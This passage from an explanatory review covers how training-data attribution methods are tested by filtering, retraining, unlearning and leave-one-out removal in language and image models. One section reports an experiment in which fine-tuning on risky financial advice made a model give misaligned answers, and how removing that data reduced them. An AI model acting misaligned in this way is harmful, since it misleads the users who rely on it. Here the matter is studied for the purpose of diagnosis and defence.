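The order reversed when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top 30 examples, retrained three models and tested each on three sets of harmful requests. Models retrained after filtering with LESS had the lowest rate of fully unsafe answers in all nine cases. But filtering didn't always help. On one set of requests, the largest model gave such answers 60.0 per cent of the time before any removal, 55.3 per cent after filtering with LESS and 74.0 per cent after filtering by representations. Jiao and colleagues averaged over repeated rounds of answers, which doesn't remove the noise from training.

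Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to filter out seven habits of a chat model, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on about 25,000 examples, then removed the top-scoring 10 or 25 per cent for each habit and repeated the fine-tuning. For most habits, no attribution method did better than random removal. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

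The methods did better when the cause was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless examples. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained:

| How they chose the examples | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
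| Similarity of internal activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Another language model's judgement | 97% | 0.0% |

The failures on ordinary habits may therefore have more to do with the habits than with the methods. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, though refusals did not increase. They suspect the model had learned many of these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any chat data brings them out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples caused these habits, so even a perfect attribution method could not have found one.

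### Unlearning the highest-scoring examples

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it does worse on chosen examples. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) proposed it as a substitute for retraining without a dataset. It takes far less computation, but it measures something different. In the ten-feature model, refitting without one point lowers that feature's parameter from 0.909 to 0.9. The simplest form of unlearning instead repeatedly changes the parameter to increase the loss on that point. This moves the parameter further from 1 until someone stops the process, and it also worsens the fit to the other nine points.

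In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied this check to the pretraining data of OLMo 3. They scored about 5.7 million documents, sorted by topic and format, for their influence on four multiple-choice tests. Within each topic, they made OLMo 3 unlearn either the highest-scoring documents or random ones, using a method designed to limit damage to the model's general abilities.

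Unlearning the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage than unlearning random ones on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. On MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, the evidence for more damage was weak for science and technology questions, and social-science questions showed no significant difference. On ARC-Challenge, a test of scientific reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents tended to do slightly less damage. The researchers never trained a model without the data, although a summary by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes the experiment as deleting it.

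The positive result is also weaker than it looks, because the attribution and the check use similar calculations. As in TracIn, a small training step on one document changes the test loss in proportion to the dot product of the training and test gradients. An attribution method based on gradient similarity should therefore predict this change well, even if it cannot predict the effect of refitting. This makes the failures on the other tests hard to dismiss. One possible cause of those failures is that the researchers took the test gradients from a chat version of the model but ran the unlearning on the base version.

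In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues call unlearning an imperfect substitute for refitting. They note that suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. They recommend using it to screen candidates, followed by retraining or further pretraining.

Attribution methods for image generators have been tested more directly, by retraining. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) describes a test that removes the training images a method ranks highest for a generated picture, then trains a new model from scratch. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that methods based on unlearning did best on such a test. These methods unlearn the generated picture instead of the training images, so their success doesn't validate the OLMo experiment.

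### Which check should count?

Supporters of practical tests can point out that most users want to find a source or clean a dataset, not forecast a refit. But BM25 and safety classifiers can do these jobs well without estimating the effect of any training example. Good performance on such a task therefore cannot show that the predicted effects are right. Each check supports a narrower claim:

| Check | Claim it can support | Question it leaves open |
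|---|---|---|
| Refitting a smaller model | The predictions hold for that model | Do they hold for the large one? |
| Repeating only fine-tuning | Certain fine-tuning examples changed the behaviour | What did pretraining contribute? |
| Retrieving known facts | The method finds documents that state a fact | Would the model lose the fact without them? |
| Selecting or filtering data | The scores are useful for that job | Are the predicted effects accurate? |
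| Unlearning | The finished model is sensitive to the examples | Would a model that never saw them be different? |

The PBRF and further training belong with unlearning here because they also start from a finished model. Matlin and colleagues point out that examples that mattered earlier may be redundant once the model has learned from them, so even an accurate account of past influence doesn't show which data would help next.

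### Effects that shrink as the training set grows

Removal can also fail as a test because taking out training data may barely change the output. The output of an image generator often cannot be traced to any one image or artist, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (August 2026). That article announced the results of *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, in which Dai and Gifford (2026) studied models that create an image by gradually removing noise. For each generated image, they measured the largest change that removing any one unit of training data could cause. A unit was a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist.

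One way to avoid thousands of refits is to average the outputs of several smaller models, each trained on part of the data. Removing a unit of data then means switching off every model that trained on it. Each unit is assigned to a different combination of models, always the same number of them, so every other unit still has at least one model left. With 20 models and ten per unit, there are 184,756 combinations, enough to remove any one of that many images without further training.

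Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these ensembles on training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or the content of the images. To check whether the ensembles caused this, they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. The effect was smaller with 1,024 training images than with 256. This confirms the trend on small datasets, but the results for large ones still depend on the ensembles. The evidence on artists is weaker because it comes from only two ensembles, trained on different art collections.

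They suspect that the cause is redundancy, because many training images contain the same useful features. The ten-feature model behaves in the same way. The table shows how three removals change its test prediction when each feature has ten points or a thousand:

| Points removed | Ten per feature | A thousand per feature |
|---|---|---|
| One point | −0.0091 | −0.000001 |
| A tenth of each feature's points | −0.0909 | −0.0011 |
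| All the points of one feature | −0.909 | −0.999 |

The second row resembles another of Dai and Gifford's experiments. They divided the digits at random into 96 units, so that each removal took out a fixed share of the data, and the effects still shrank as the dataset grew. In the third row, the effect grows slightly because no remaining points contain the same information as the removed ones.

Dai argues in MIT's announcement that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece did not affect it. This is reasonable for one piece at a time, but pieces that have no effect individually may still have one together. Dai also told *The Art Newspaper* that a generator trained without a David Hockney painting might still produce something like it from parodies and other traces in the data (Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists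 find*). Dai and Gifford accept that their results don't rule out attribution to larger groups. They also note that very large models occasionally copy a training image almost exactly, and that their findings describe typical outputs.

Training noise makes leave-one-out tests difficult, and they become even less informative as the training set grows, because a method that predicted no effect for every example would be almost exactly right. Removing larger groups makes the tests more informative only if the remaining data cannot replace those groups, and finding such groups is part of what attribution methods are meant to do.

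Experimenters can avoid the expense of refitting by training an existing model further on new data. Because they know what they added, they can test whether an attribution method finds it. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes more than 18,000 image generators, each trained further on one new object or artistic style. The experimenters chose additions with clear, recognisable content, so a method's success on them is weak evidence that it can trace an ordinary image to the redundant data in the original training set.
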